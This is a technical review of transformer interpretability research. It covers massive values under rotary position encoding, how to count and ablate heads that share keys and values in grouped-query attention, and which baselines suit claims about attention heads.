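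If the models sometimes failed to answer the yes-or-no questions too, the chance correction subtracts too much. Suppose the disrupted Llama gave no valid answer to 10% of the Art questions. Its 64% would then come from the other 90%, and the loss of knowledge would be about 51% instead of 68%. Reporting how often each model gave a valid answer would show whether this happened.

The tasks also differ in how much a model has to write. If each generated token had a 3% chance of being wrong, a one-word answer would be right 97% of the time, but a 100-token solution would be free of errors only 5% of the time. This could explain much of the drop on GSM8K, but it can't explain the passkey result, where the answer is only a six-digit number.

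The fairest comparison in the paper uses a yes-or-no question preceded by false information. The prompt includes the false statement that New York has become a city in the United Kingdom, then asks whether it is still in the United States. The intact models answered correctly about half the time, and the disrupted ones did noticeably better. Jin and colleagues describe 50% as guessing, but a model that always followed the false statement would score zero, so the intact models may have been following it about half the time. Either way, disruption made the models less likely to be misled while leaving them able to read the question. This is good evidence that the damage falls partly on the use of context, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from a special function of the large values, from their size alone, or from the greater distance to the misleading sentence.

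Jin and colleagues also compared quantization methods, which store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Two methods that protect large values kept accuracy high on every task. A third, which doesn't protect them, lost about a quarter of the original accuracy on mathematics but little on stored knowledge. But the methods also differ in how they treat the rest of the model, and mathematics again needs the longest answers.

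### Frequency as well as size

Massive values are mostly in slowly rotating coordinates, so disrupting them also disrupts slow frequencies. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tried to separate the two effects. The task was to find a five-character code hidden in text from old books. In OLMo-2-7B, Bayram picked the 30 heads that attended most reliably to the code and set 16 of each head's 128 coordinates to zero. Zeroing the 16 slowest cut accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, while zeroing the 16 with the largest query weights left it unchanged. Zeroing the 32 slowest cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 98% when 32 coordinates were chosen at random.

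Removing the 16 slowest coordinates raised perplexity on ordinary text only slightly, from 2.17 to 2.19. This supports part of what Jin and colleagues argue, since slow coordinates in a few heads mattered much more for finding something in the prompt than for predicting text. The difference was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where perplexity rose by 10%.

Bayram concludes that frequency matters and size doesn't, but the test may not have removed the massive values at all. It ranked coordinates by the size of their rows in the query weight matrix, and a larger row doesn't always produce a larger value. For an input of (80, 1), a row of (0.1, 0) gives 8, while a row of (0, 2), which is 20 times larger, gives only 2. Qwen2.5 also adds a large constant to its queries and keys that the weight matrix doesn't include.

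Distance seems to matter as well. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, gave models 20 documents followed by a question that one of the documents answered. They masked the 16 slowest coordinates in the heads that attended most to the documents. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, when it was in the last. OLMo-2 showed a milder version of the same pattern, while Qwen2.5 lost about two-thirds of its accuracy at all three positions tested. At least in Llama, "contextual knowledge" is too broad a name for what the slow coordinates support, because the model could still use nearby text without them.

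Bayram suggests that slow pairs track position over long distances. They could instead carry content that has to stay recognisable from far away. *LeRoPE* cites evidence that removing the rotation from pairs slower than the high-norm band does little harm, which supports the second idea.

The remaining coordinates do affect performance, though Jin and colleagues give them a minor role. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) changed only the strength of the fast-rotating components and improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on long-context tasks by up to 25 points. That is the largest gain among many tasks, so the typical gain is presumably smaller.

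An experiment in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) comes closer to testing size alone. It shuffled the lengths of keys at the same position across different texts, leaving their directions unchanged. In a standard model with 190 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.188, a 21% increase in perplexity, so the length of a key carries information about its particular token. In a model that normalises its queries and keys, the same shuffle raised the loss by only 0.00012, as one would expect if the lengths hardly vary. A similar shuffle of just the massive coordinates would be a much better control than removing the smallest ones, because it would keep the large values but attach them to the wrong tokens.

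### Attention sinks as another explanation

Disrupting massive values may also break attention sinks. In the Gemma 7B apostrophe head, for example, much of the start token's advantage comes from a single slow pair. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes a general version in which queries and keys form two separate clusters. This separation keeps the scores of ordinary tokens low, so attention goes to the sink by default. If the clusters move closer together, ordinary tokens get spuriously high scores that draw attention away from the sink.

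*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct test in two multimodal models. Zeroing only the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' keys moved attention away from the sinks and lowered scores on two benchmarks.

If sinks act as an off switch, breaking them makes heads add unwanted information at every token. This would probably do more harm in a long review than in a one-line question about Lodz, even if massive values had no special connection to contextual knowledge. Researchers could test this by disrupting the massive values, then restoring each head's original attention weight on the first token and dividing the rest among the other tokens. If passkey retrieval recovered, the loss of the sinks would be the likely cause of the earlier failure.

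### Removing rotary encoding from a trained model

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, showed that rotary encoding can help a model learn and then be removed after training. Their method, DroPE, removes the rotation and briefly retrains the model at its original context length. They trained three small models for 16,000 steps each: one with rotary encoding, one without it, and one with it for only the first 14,000 steps. The third model matched the first model's perplexity and beat the second's.

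In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher counted massive values in Llama-2-7B and in its DroPE version, using the same fivefold threshold. Over ten texts, the original model averaged about 1,476 massive values in queries, or about 1.4 per head. The DroPE version averaged 901, which is 39% fewer, and had 11% fewer in keys. The researcher then replaced the top massive coordinate of each head with the mean and tested both models.

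| Test | Questions | Llama-2-7B | Disrupted | DroPE version | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 20 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| IMDB | 100 | 44% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 79% | 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60% | 52% | 73% | 67% |

The passkey result is striking because the disruption made the original model fail completely but left the altered model's score unchanged at 60%. But 60% is only 12 passkeys out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop. The altered model was also worse at the task before the disruption. On IMDB, both models scored below chance even before the disruption, so we can learn little from those scores.

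The Cities result counts against the original claim. Disruption removed 81% of Llama-2-7B's above-chance accuracy on Cities, so in this model it impaired recall of stored knowledge almost as much as passkey retrieval. The altered model improved on the same questions when disrupted, which might reflect a change in how often it answers yes.

The intervention was also not equally strong in the two models. If the altered model's largest coordinates are less extreme, removing them takes away less of each score. In another test, the altered model still depended on its massive values. Setting them all to zero raised its perplexity from 1.49 to 22.7, compared with 1.30 to 1,508.5 in the original. Loss per token rose by 2.7 in the altered model and 7.1 in the original, so the original was about 2.6 times as sensitive. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero did almost nothing in either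 model, but those coordinates were mostly of ordinary size. The low starting perplexities also mean that both models could predict the test text almost perfectly, which isn't typical of normal use.

### Models that never had rotary encoding

Jin and colleagues found bands of massive values in every rotary model they plotted and none in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use rotary encoding. The first three are older models that differ from the rotary models in many other ways, so Jamba is the most useful comparison. However, the Jamba plot is labelled layer 10 and reportedly shows only two heads, while layer 10 has no attention heads in the Jamba-Mini layout described earlier. Somebody should check what the plot shows before using it as evidence.

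Chiang and Yogatama ran a cleaner but much smaller comparison, training a single attention head to look up values with and without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, the head learned small values in the fast-rotating coordinates and relied on the slow ones; neither pattern appeared without it. This is good evidence that rotation can cause uneven sizes, though a toy head may not produce anything as extreme as a massive value.

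Full-sized models trained without rotary encoding are hard to use for this test because they are usually worse overall. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), models with 1 and 8 billion parameters ended with a higher loss without rotary encoding. Among the smaller models, applying it to only 4% of the coordinates also led to a higher loss. Models with 10% or more matched full rotary encoding, which makes them better candidates. Their unrotated coordinates are interchangeable, so any large values there shouldn't line up from head to head. If a 10% model had no shared band among its slow coordinates and still found passkeys as well as a fully rotary one, finding passkeys wouldn't require the band. It might still require large values scattered over different coordinates, and only a disruption experiment with matched sizes would show that.

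### Cause, dependence and need

Rotary encoding and training together cause the shared bands of massive values. The retraining experiments in the previous section are better evidence for this than any comparison of existing models. Jin and colleagues also found the pattern in queries and keys before rotation, so the trained weights produce it. This would explain why most of the massive keys remain when researchers remove the rotation and retrain only briefly.

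The rotary models in these experiments depend heavily on their large values. Replacing one coordinate in 128 throughout the prompt usually stopped Llama-3-8B from finding a six-digit number in a passage of fewer than 128 tokens. The large values therefore count as part of an architecture-shaped function, because the model learned and uses them and rotary encoding determines their form. Calling that function "contextual knowledge" goes beyond the evidence. Replacing the values seems to impair the use of information from further back in the prompt most, but breaking the attention sinks or removing any equally large part of the attention scores could have the same effect.

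It is still unclear whether a model needs massive values to use its context. The DroPE version of Llama-2-7B suggests that it doesn't, but that model kept most of its massive values, and the evidence comes from only 12 passkeys.

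## Counting and ablating heads that share keys and values

Jin and colleagues disrupted single coordinates inside each head, but claims about circuits more often rest on removing whole heads and counting how many removals it takes to break a behaviour. In a GQA model, that count depends on whether a "head" means a query head or a KV head. Removing one KV head also takes out the several query heads that share it, so a circuit can look small just because each of these group removals is counted as one.

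### What each edit removes

Query head 14 of Llama-3.1-8B shares KV head 3 with heads 12, 13 and 15. The table shows the effect of setting different parts of that group to zero at every token.

| Set to zero | Query heads affected | What they do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of head 14 | 1 | Attend equally to all visible tokens |
| Output of head 14 | 1 | Write nothing |
| Keys of KV head 3 | 4 | Attend equally to all visible tokens |
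| Values of KV head 3 | 4 | Write nothing |

Zeroing queries or keys makes every score zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so the affected heads still write a plain average of the values. Zeroing the key of a single token to hide it can instead make all four heads that share the key attend to it. If the other tokens have scores around −5, the edited token's score of 0 gives it about 150 times as much weight as each of them.

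Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-WANDA*, give an exact version of this asymmetry for single weights. Their method prunes a model by deleting the query and key weights that matter least. They measure the cost of a deletion as the total squared change in the query-key products, before rotation and without the causal mask. For a weight $w$ that connects input feature $j$ to coordinate $i$ of a query or a key, the costs are

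$$S^{Q}=w^2\,\|X_j\|^2\,\|K_i\|^2,\qquad S^{K}=w^2\,\|X_j\|^2\sum_{h\in\text{group}}\|Q^{(h)}_i\|^2$$

where $X_j$, $K_i$ and $Q^{(h)}_i$ collect the values of that feature or coordinate over all the tokens. The key cost is a sum over every query head in the group. If all the squared lengths are 1, deleting a key weight in Llama-3.1-8B costs four times as much as deleting a query weight of the same size, while in an MHA model the two cost the same. KV components therefore tend to look more important as groups get larger, whatever the model has learned.

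Analysts can lose track of which edit their software is making. The key and value hooks in TransformerLens default to one entry per KV head, so a loop over 32 head numbers fails when it reaches entry 8. Dividing the head number by four and rounding down lets the code run, but heads 12 to 15 then all trigger the same edit and get the same score. With the ungrouping setting on, the library computes a separate copy of the keys and values for each query head, so zeroing entry 14 affects only head 14. This experiment is useful, but no change to the model's actual key or value weights could produce the same effect.

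### Choosing the unit and reporting it

A claim about where a head attends or what it writes concerns a query head. A claim about what the model stores at one token for later tokens to read concerns a KV head. Since many claims could be either, it's safest to measure both:

1. Replace the output of each query head separately and record the damage.
2. Replace all the outputs in each KV group together and record the joint damage.
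3. Compare every head's output in the edited layer before and after. With $r$ query heads per group, one output should have changed in the separate test and $r$ in the joint test.
4. List each KV head only once when ranking KV heads.
5. Report the count in both units with the totals, for example "one of 256 KV heads, or four of 1,024 query heads".
6. If the comparison includes an MHA model, remove its heads in sets of $r$ from one layer as well as singly.

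Suppose that removing heads 12 to 15 separately lowers the logit difference by 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1, and removing them together lowers it by 1.8. Head 14 accounts for most of the drop, and reporting KV head 3 as the component would include three heads that contribute little. If the separate drops were all 0.1 and the joint drop still 1.8, the KV group would be the better unit to report, because the four heads might be compensating for one another or all depending on something that the shared values carry.

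The choice of replacement also matters for the joint test. Zeroing the shared values is the same edit as zeroing all four outputs, but replacing the values with their average is not the same as replacing each output with its own average. Attention weights sum to one, so if every token has the average value, each head outputs that average wherever it attends. A head that normally attends to an attention sink, whose value is close to zero, would then output a full-sized vector. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, avoid this problem by knocking out a KV head another way: they replace the output of every query head that reads it with that query head's own average over other prompts. They do this only at the last token, so the test measures what the heads read when the model answers and leaves earlier steps unchanged.

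*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) is a good example of reporting to follow because readers can convert its counts into query heads without guessing. Its models have six attention layers, each with two KV heads and eight query heads. The study assigns one learned importance score to each KV head, 12 in all. It defines a "masked head" as a KV head whose four query heads can read only a restricted context, not as a head with zero output.

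Sometimes a study has to score one unit and edit another. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) scores each query head by which of two parts of the prompt it draws on more, then edits the shared values of a KV head if *any* query head in its group has a bad score. This rule suits the study's purpose of blocking an unwanted signal by every route, but it would be a poor way to count bad heads because the result rises with group size. If 10% of query heads were bad and scattered at random, the rule would flag 10% of KV heads in an MHA model, 34% with groups of four and 47% with groups of six.

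### Three Pythia models against three Qwen2.5 models

In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), Venkatesh concludes that GQA produces far more concentrated and stable circuits than MHA, and that this difference affects how hard a model is to analyse more than its size does. If so, safety researchers would have a reason to prefer GQA models for detailed study. The paper compares Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, which use MHA, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion, which use GQA.

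The models did three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence with whichever of two names hasn't been repeated. In induction, it continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. For factual recall, Venkatesh wrote 493 prompts, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is", that cover ten subjects and have one-token answers. The main measure is how many ablations it takes to do 80% damage.

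At about 1.5 billion parameters, Pythia needed more ablations than Qwen on every task, but the two models have very different numbers of parts to remove. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), each with its own keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 query heads (28 layers of 12) but only 56 KV heads (2 per layer), so each KV head serves six query heads.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B ablations | Share of its 384 heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B ablations | Share if these are query heads | Share if these are KV heads |
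|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Induction | 22 | 5.7% | 6 | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Shared facts | 50 | 13.0% | 1 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

If each ablation removed one query head, Qwen's circuits are more concentrated than the other model's on all three tasks. If each removed a different KV head, Qwen's circuits are more concentrated only for facts, and less concentrated for indirect objects and induction. Counting the query heads removed in this second case gives the same result. Qwen loses 6 to the other model's 2 for indirect objects, 36 to 22 for induction, and 6 to 50 for facts.

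The reversal doesn't show that Qwen's circuits are more spread out. One of the six query heads that share a KV head might produce the whole effect, and removing the KV head couldn't reveal that. Two important query heads in the same group would also count as a single component, the lowest possible count.

Sharing alone may not explain the induction result either. If 22 important query heads were scattered at random over Qwen's 56 groups, they would fall in about 19, far more than six. Perhaps the important heads cluster in a few groups, Qwen has fewer than 22 of them, or removing their neighbours causes much of the damage. Ablating each query head's output separately would distinguish these possibilities.

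### Which unit the study removed

For indirect objects, the evidence suggests that each ablation removed a whole KV head. Venkatesh explains the Qwen results by noting that ablating one KV head removes several consecutive query heads at once. The lists of the five most important heads fit this explanation. Pythia-1.4B's five are in different layers, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, in that order. Heads 6 to 11 of that layer share one KV head. If ablating any of them removes that KV head, all six tie and a top-five list shows the first five.

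The smallest Qwen model has groups of seven heads, and its list runs from head 0 to head 4 of layer 23, all from one group. The 7-billion-parameter model also has groups of seven, and its list runs from head 1 to head 5 of layer 0, again all from one group. If all seven heads in that group had tied exactly, the software should have listed head 0 first. Rounding could explain why it didn't, as could a sorting routine that doesn't keep tied entries in order. The heads might also really differ, in which case they weren't tied.

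The table for factual recall contains a similar clue. The top heads in the three Qwen models are L4H7, L0H6 and L0H0, where L is the layer and H is the query head. Each is the first query head of its KV group, since groups start at heads 0 and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and at multiples of seven in the other two models. We would expect this if all the heads in a group tie and the software returns the first. Three heads chosen at random, one from each model, would all be first in their groups only about once in 294 tries. This explanation is still only inferred from the numbering. Printing the scores to full precision would test it, because heads that trigger the same edit should have the same score apart from rounding.

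The unit ablated for induction is less certain. The study's induction heatmap plots how much attention each query head pays to the token it should copy, and this differs between query heads in the same group. If the ablations followed that ranking but removed KV heads, the six top-ranked query heads could belong to anywhere from one to six KV heads, or 1.8% to 10.7% of the model's KV heads. The contrast with Pythia reverses only if they belong to at least four. The high scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B are spread over roughly layers 14 to 20, so more than one KV head is likely, but the reversal is less certain than for indirect objects.

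Ties would also change how the results look. In the study's heatmaps for indirect objects, Pythia's important heads are scattered over many layers, while each Qwen model has a single bright band. If one edit sets the scores of six or seven neighbouring cells, an important KV head will always appear as a band. A copy of Qwen2.5 with random weights would also show blocks of equal scores, so the blocks would come from the architecture. The random copy wouldn't predict which block is brightest in the trained model, so that finding needs a different test.

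Rerunning the ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B would settle how many heads to count, without any training. The analyst would remove the outputs of heads 6 to 11 in layer 0 one at a time, then all together. If removing a single output causes 80% of the damage on indirect objects, the claim of a one-head circuit holds even when each output counts as a separate head. If the damage requires removing all six, the fair comparison is six heads in Qwen against two in Pythia.

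### A circuit in layer 0 or a broken model

Only the contrast in factual recall survives the recount, at 50 ablations against one. But the KV head behind Qwen's result may not be specific to facts. If the ties are real, the same KV head in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B ranks first for both factual recall and indirect objects. The same holds for one KV head in layer 0 of the 7-billion-parameter model. Recalling the symbol for gold has little in common with choosing between two names in a sentence, so ablating these heads may damage the model generally rather than remove a specific ability.

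Layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two KV heads, so removing one takes out half the layer's attention heads, and every later layer builds on what remains. Damaging this layer could also disturb attention sinks throughout the model, since Kiya and colleagues found that sinks depend mainly on the first few layers. A model that has stopped working gives right and wrong answers about the same score, so it shows nearly 100% damage on any task measured by logit difference, even if the removed KV head had nothing to do with that task.

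Venkatesh included a control in a middle layer. This can rule out the possibility that removing any KV head would do this much harm. It can't show that layer 0 contains a circuit for facts, because the model may depend on layer 0 for everything. Showing that would require a control from layer 0, such as its other KV head, and a measurement of the loss on ordinary text.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used both kinds of check on layer 0 of another model. Removing four selected heads impaired the study's probe task. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss on general text from 1.706 to 3.963, a more than ninefold rise in perplexity. After that much damage, we can learn almost nothing about a task from a low score on it. Removing half a layer in Qwen falls between these two cases, and we would need measurements to know which one it resembles.

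A design difference unrelated to GQA could also make layer 0 more fragile in Qwen. In Pythia, each layer's feed-forward network reads the same input as the layer's attention heads. In Qwen2.5, it reads the residual stream after those heads have written to it. Removing attention heads from layer 0 therefore changes the input to that layer's feed-forward network in Qwen but not in Pythia.

Pythia's count of 50 also seems to depend on the choice of facts. The table above uses a set of facts shared between the models, which are easier than the facts selected for each Pythia model separately. A supplementary test compares the two sets:

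| Model and facts | Average logit gap | Layer of the top head | Score of the top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, own facts | 1.006 | 12 | 0.903 |
| Pythia-1.4B, shared facts | 1.202 | 23 | 0.552 |
| Pythia-6.9B, own facts | 0.647 | 4 | 0.655 |
| Pythia-6.9B, shared facts | 1.098 | 16 | 0.827 |

On the indirect-object task, a head's score is the drop in logit difference when that head is removed. If the scores here mean the same thing, removing one head from Pythia-1.4B would eliminate 90% of the logit difference on the model's own facts but only 46% on the shared facts. On its own facts, the model would then reach 80% damage after one ablation, as Qwen does. Removing one head from Pythia-6.9B would eliminate the whole logit difference on that model's own facts and 75% on the shared facts. An MHA model can apparently have a bottleneck too, depending on the questions.

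### Training data and recipe

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families differ in training data and training recipe as well as in attention design. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. The models also differ in their tokenisers, their normalisation and the share of each head's dimensions that use rotary position embeddings.

Circuits can differ between training pipelines even when the type of attention is the same. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, all of which use MHA. The procedure picks out heads whose attention fits a task, ablates them, and compares the damage with that from ablating matched random heads. Xu tried it on four tasks, including indirect object identification. The procedure worked across the three models, but the circuits it identified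 differed. We should therefore expect a Pythia model and a Qwen model to differ with or without GQA. Comparing three sizes from each family doesn't help much, because models in a family share most of their training recipe.

### What a matched experiment would look like

To isolate the effect of GQA, researchers would train models that differ only in their number of KV heads. For example, every model could have 16 query heads per layer, with 16, 4 or 1 KV heads. All the models would train on the same data in the same order.

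When comparing circuits in MHA and GQA models, the number of query heads has to stay fixed. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) varied the grouping while holding the total of query and KV heads constant, to keep the number of attention parameters the same. With a total of 24, an MHA model has 12 query heads and 12 KV heads, while a GQA model with five query heads per KV head has 20 and 4. Holding the total constant was reasonable for a study of loss, but in a study of circuits the GQA model would have eight more query heads per layer over which to spread its functions. It would probably also be a better model, since *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) found in tests at 1.2 billion parameters that adding query heads lowers the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads.

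Removing KV heads while keeping the query heads fixed makes the model smaller. The researchers could widen the feed-forward network to make up the difference, or train another MHA model of the smaller size to see whether the missing parameters matter.

Each design would also need several random seeds and checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm behind a behaviour tended to persist, but different heads could take over its parts, and the size of the circuit fluctuated. A single pair of checkpoints could easily show 22 heads against 6 for reasons unrelated to GQA. Circuit size also correlated with model size, which is another reason to compare models of the same size.

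The measurements would follow the procedure above, with one addition. In the MHA model, heads 0 to 3 share nothing, so removing them together is a natural control for removing a KV group of four. Since head order is arbitrary in an MHA model, the researchers should average over many random sets of four from the same layer. They should also find the most damaging set, because a trained GQA model may have gathered related heads into one group. (How similar the heads in a group are to begin with is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

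If both designs need about the same number of query heads removed to reach 80% damage, the concentration in the KV counts comes from the choice of unit to count. If the GQA model reliably needs fewer, GQA does concentrate circuits, and the result would count as a function shaped by architecture. The totals could also match while the important query heads fall into fewer KV groups than chance would predict. In that case, GQA would affect where a function is located without making the circuit smaller.

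No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest is by Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, who trained models of about 1.2 billion parameters with 1, 4 and 16 query heads per KV head, using equal amounts of compute. Their question was whether later layers do useful work, so they tested layers and not heads:

| Query heads per KV head | Perplexity | Loss change from swapping two layers | Share of layers that do useful nonlinear work |
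|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MHA) | 14.52 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 14.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 14.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The middle column is the average change as a fraction of the original loss, so a higher figure means the layers are less interchangeable. For the last column, the researchers replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layers where this raised the loss by more than 10%. The rise from 0.81 to 0.87 is a difference of one layer, from 13 to 14. The swapping result is more interesting because it increases steadily with group size while perplexity hardly changes. This suggests that sharing keys and values may make layers more distinct, though the size of the effect is uncertain without repeated runs. Swapping layers doesn't measure how many heads a behaviour needs. Ablating heads in these three models would be the quickest way to get a first answer.

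Zhu and colleagues also trained a matched set of models, based on Qwen3-0.6B, with 16 query heads and 1, 4 or 8 KV heads per layer. The set has no MHA model, so it could show a trend with group size but not the contrast that Venkatesh describes. The model with one KV head per layer is an extreme case of the unit problem, because knocking out a KV head removes all the attention in that layer. A map of its important KV heads therefore shows only which layers are important.

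It would take less compute to convert an MHA model such as Pythia-1.4B to GQA with heads in groups of four, using the averaging and brief retraining that Ainslie and colleagues used. The control would be the original model after the same amount of extra training, so both models would share their data, size and history. Because the converted model inherits circuits that formed under MHA, the comparison would show whether grouping changes an existing circuit, but it could miss any effect GQA has while circuits first form.

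## Choosing a baseline that contains the same architecture

Training matched models takes a lot of compute, so most studies of attention heads compare their finding with a baseline that takes less. The baseline has to keep whatever part of the architecture could produce the pattern by itself. If it removes that part along with the claimed function, the trained model will beat the baseline whether or not the model learned that function.

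*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against a randomised copy of the network, though it calls this a low bar. It gives the example of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences still had some success at predicting sentiment. The paper's title refers to a similar demonstration in neuroscience from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many spots without correcting for chance hits.

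### What each baseline keeps

| Baseline | What it keeps | If the trained model differs from it | If the two look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among heads | Number and sizes of the groups | Labels and pattern are related, for whatever reason | No evidence of a relation |
| Heads shuffled within each layer | Depth | Heads in the same layer differ, perhaps only because some share keys and values | Depth is enough to explain the pattern |
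| Whole KV groups shuffled within each layer | Depth, and any resemblance within groups | Some KV groups differ from others in the claimed way | Depth and sharing are enough |
| Query heads shuffled within each KV group | Depth, and every head's KV group | Heads with the same keys and values differ, so the cause lies in their own queries or output weights | The finding concerns KV groups, not single heads |
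| Same architecture, random weights | The whole architecture | Training produced the pattern, which may still be architecture-shaped | Built-in pattern |
| Model retrained with one design choice changed | Everything except that choice and the luck of the training run | Architecture-shaped function | Learned function that this choice doesn't explain |

The verdicts in the last row also require an ablation, since none of these baselines shows that the model uses the pattern. The baselines also can't detect readout errors, because code that slices the trained model wrongly will slice the random copy wrongly too, making the false pattern look built into the architecture.

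Shuffling heads and shuffling KV groups can give very different p-values. Suppose an analyst labels eight of the 32 query heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B "long-range", and they turn out to be exactly two KV groups. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight heads from 32, and only 28 of them consist of two whole groups, so shuffling single heads gives this pattern a p-value of about three in a million. Shuffling whole groups always produces two whole groups, so the p-value is 1. The low p-value from shuffling single heads shows that heads in a group resemble one another, which their shared keys might explain. Shuffling whole groups has only 28 possible outcomes here, so it can't give a p-value below 3.6% from a single layer, and the analyst has to pool many layers.

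### Heads as nodes in a network

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow methods from brain imaging to map how all the heads in a model relate to one another. They use Llama-3.1-8B to check that the methods recover a structure known in advance, the KV groups. They fixed their three hypotheses before collecting any data from that model.

Their structural measure uses only the weights. For a head $A$ and a head $B$ in a later layer, it estimates how strongly $A$'s output can affect $B$'s queries, keys and values:

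$$S_Q=\|W_{OV}^A\,W_Q^B (W_K^B)^\top\|,\quad S_K=\|W_{OV}^A\,W_K^B (W_Q^B)^\top\|,\quad S_V=\|W_{OV}^A\,W_V^B W_O^B\|$$

Here $W_{OV}^A$ is the product of $A$'s value and output matrices, the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and vectors multiply matrices from the left. Each later head has a list of 32 connection strengths for a given earlier layer, one per source head. Li and colleagues compare these lists by cosine similarity.

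To measure function, they record each head's activity, the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, at each of about 50,000 tokens. They correlate activity between heads after removing the part predictable from the residual stream's length. An algorithm that isn't given the KV groups then divides the heads into communities with correlated activity.

| Measure | Same KV group | Comparison |
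|---|---|---|
| Cosine, query pathway | 0.981 | 0.958 (different groups) |
| Cosine, key pathway | 0.997 | 0.958 (different groups) |
| Cosine, value pathway | 0.995 | 0.942 (different groups) |
| Correlation of activity | 0.360 | 0.176 (different groups, same layer) |
| Share of a group's heads in its main community | 79.5% | 68.5% (heads shuffled within layers) |

All five differences are far larger than shuffling produces, so they are clearly related to the KV groups. We still need to determine how many of them the shared weights alone would produce.

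The key and value results mostly come from the architecture, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Heads 12 to 15 share $W_K$, so the product $W_{OV}^A W_K^B$ is the same matrix for all four, and only the last factor differs. Connection strengths are always positive, so any two lists of them have a fairly high cosine, which makes the contrast look small. Two unrelated lists whose entries vary by about 21% would have a cosine of 0.958. The distance from 1 is more informative. For keys it is 0.003 within groups and 0.042 between them, a fourteenfold difference.

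For the query pathway, the corresponding distances are 0.019 and 0.042. Li and colleagues call this result non-trivial because each head has its own queries, but the formula for $S_Q$ also contains the shared $W_K$. If the shared keys have a few very large coordinates, as keys in rotary models often do, those coordinates dominate the measure for all four heads, whether or not their queries are alike. Dropping $W_K$ and comparing $\|W_{OV}^A W_Q^B\|$, which requires only the weights, would show whether the queries themselves are similar.

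Shared weights make correlated activity more likely, because a token with a tiny value vector shrinks the output of any head in the group that attends to it. But heads 12 and 13, which average the same values, can still have output lengths that vary independently if one attends to token 5 and the other to token 90. To measure the effect of sharing, an analyst could make every head attend evenly to all visible tokens and recompute the correlations. If heads in the same group were still more correlated with each other than with heads outside it, the difference would come from the values and output weights, not from where the heads attend.

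The community result adds little to the correlations it is computed from, and the effect is smaller than the 79.5% figure suggests. On average, 3.2 of a group's four heads fall in the same community, against 2.7 after shuffling. Li and colleagues put this difference at about 16 standard deviations, so it is not due to chance, but it amounts to only half a head per group. The 79.5% also doesn't show that the algorithm found the KV groups, because a partition that put all 1,024 heads in one community would score 100%.

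### The missing control for Llama

Li and colleagues ran a random-weight control for GPT-2 Small, which uses multi-head attention and has no KV groups, but they report none for Llama. We can roughly predict what a Llama control would show.

Products of large random matrices all have nearly the same size. With independent normal weights and Llama's dimensions, the connection strengths would vary by only about half a percent, and the lists of strengths for heads in different groups would have a cosine of about 0.99997. Group-mates would be even more similar on keys and values because of the architecture alone, and a shuffling test would probably detect this even in the random copy. But the difference in cosine for keys would be about 0.00003, compared with 0.039 in the trained model. The architecture makes group-mates nearly identical, and training makes different groups read from different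 sources.

For the query pathway, the random copy should show almost no advantage for group-mates, because random keys weight all the coordinates about equally. Most of the observed gap would then come from training, though the comparison wouldn't show whether the cause is uneven keys or similar queries.

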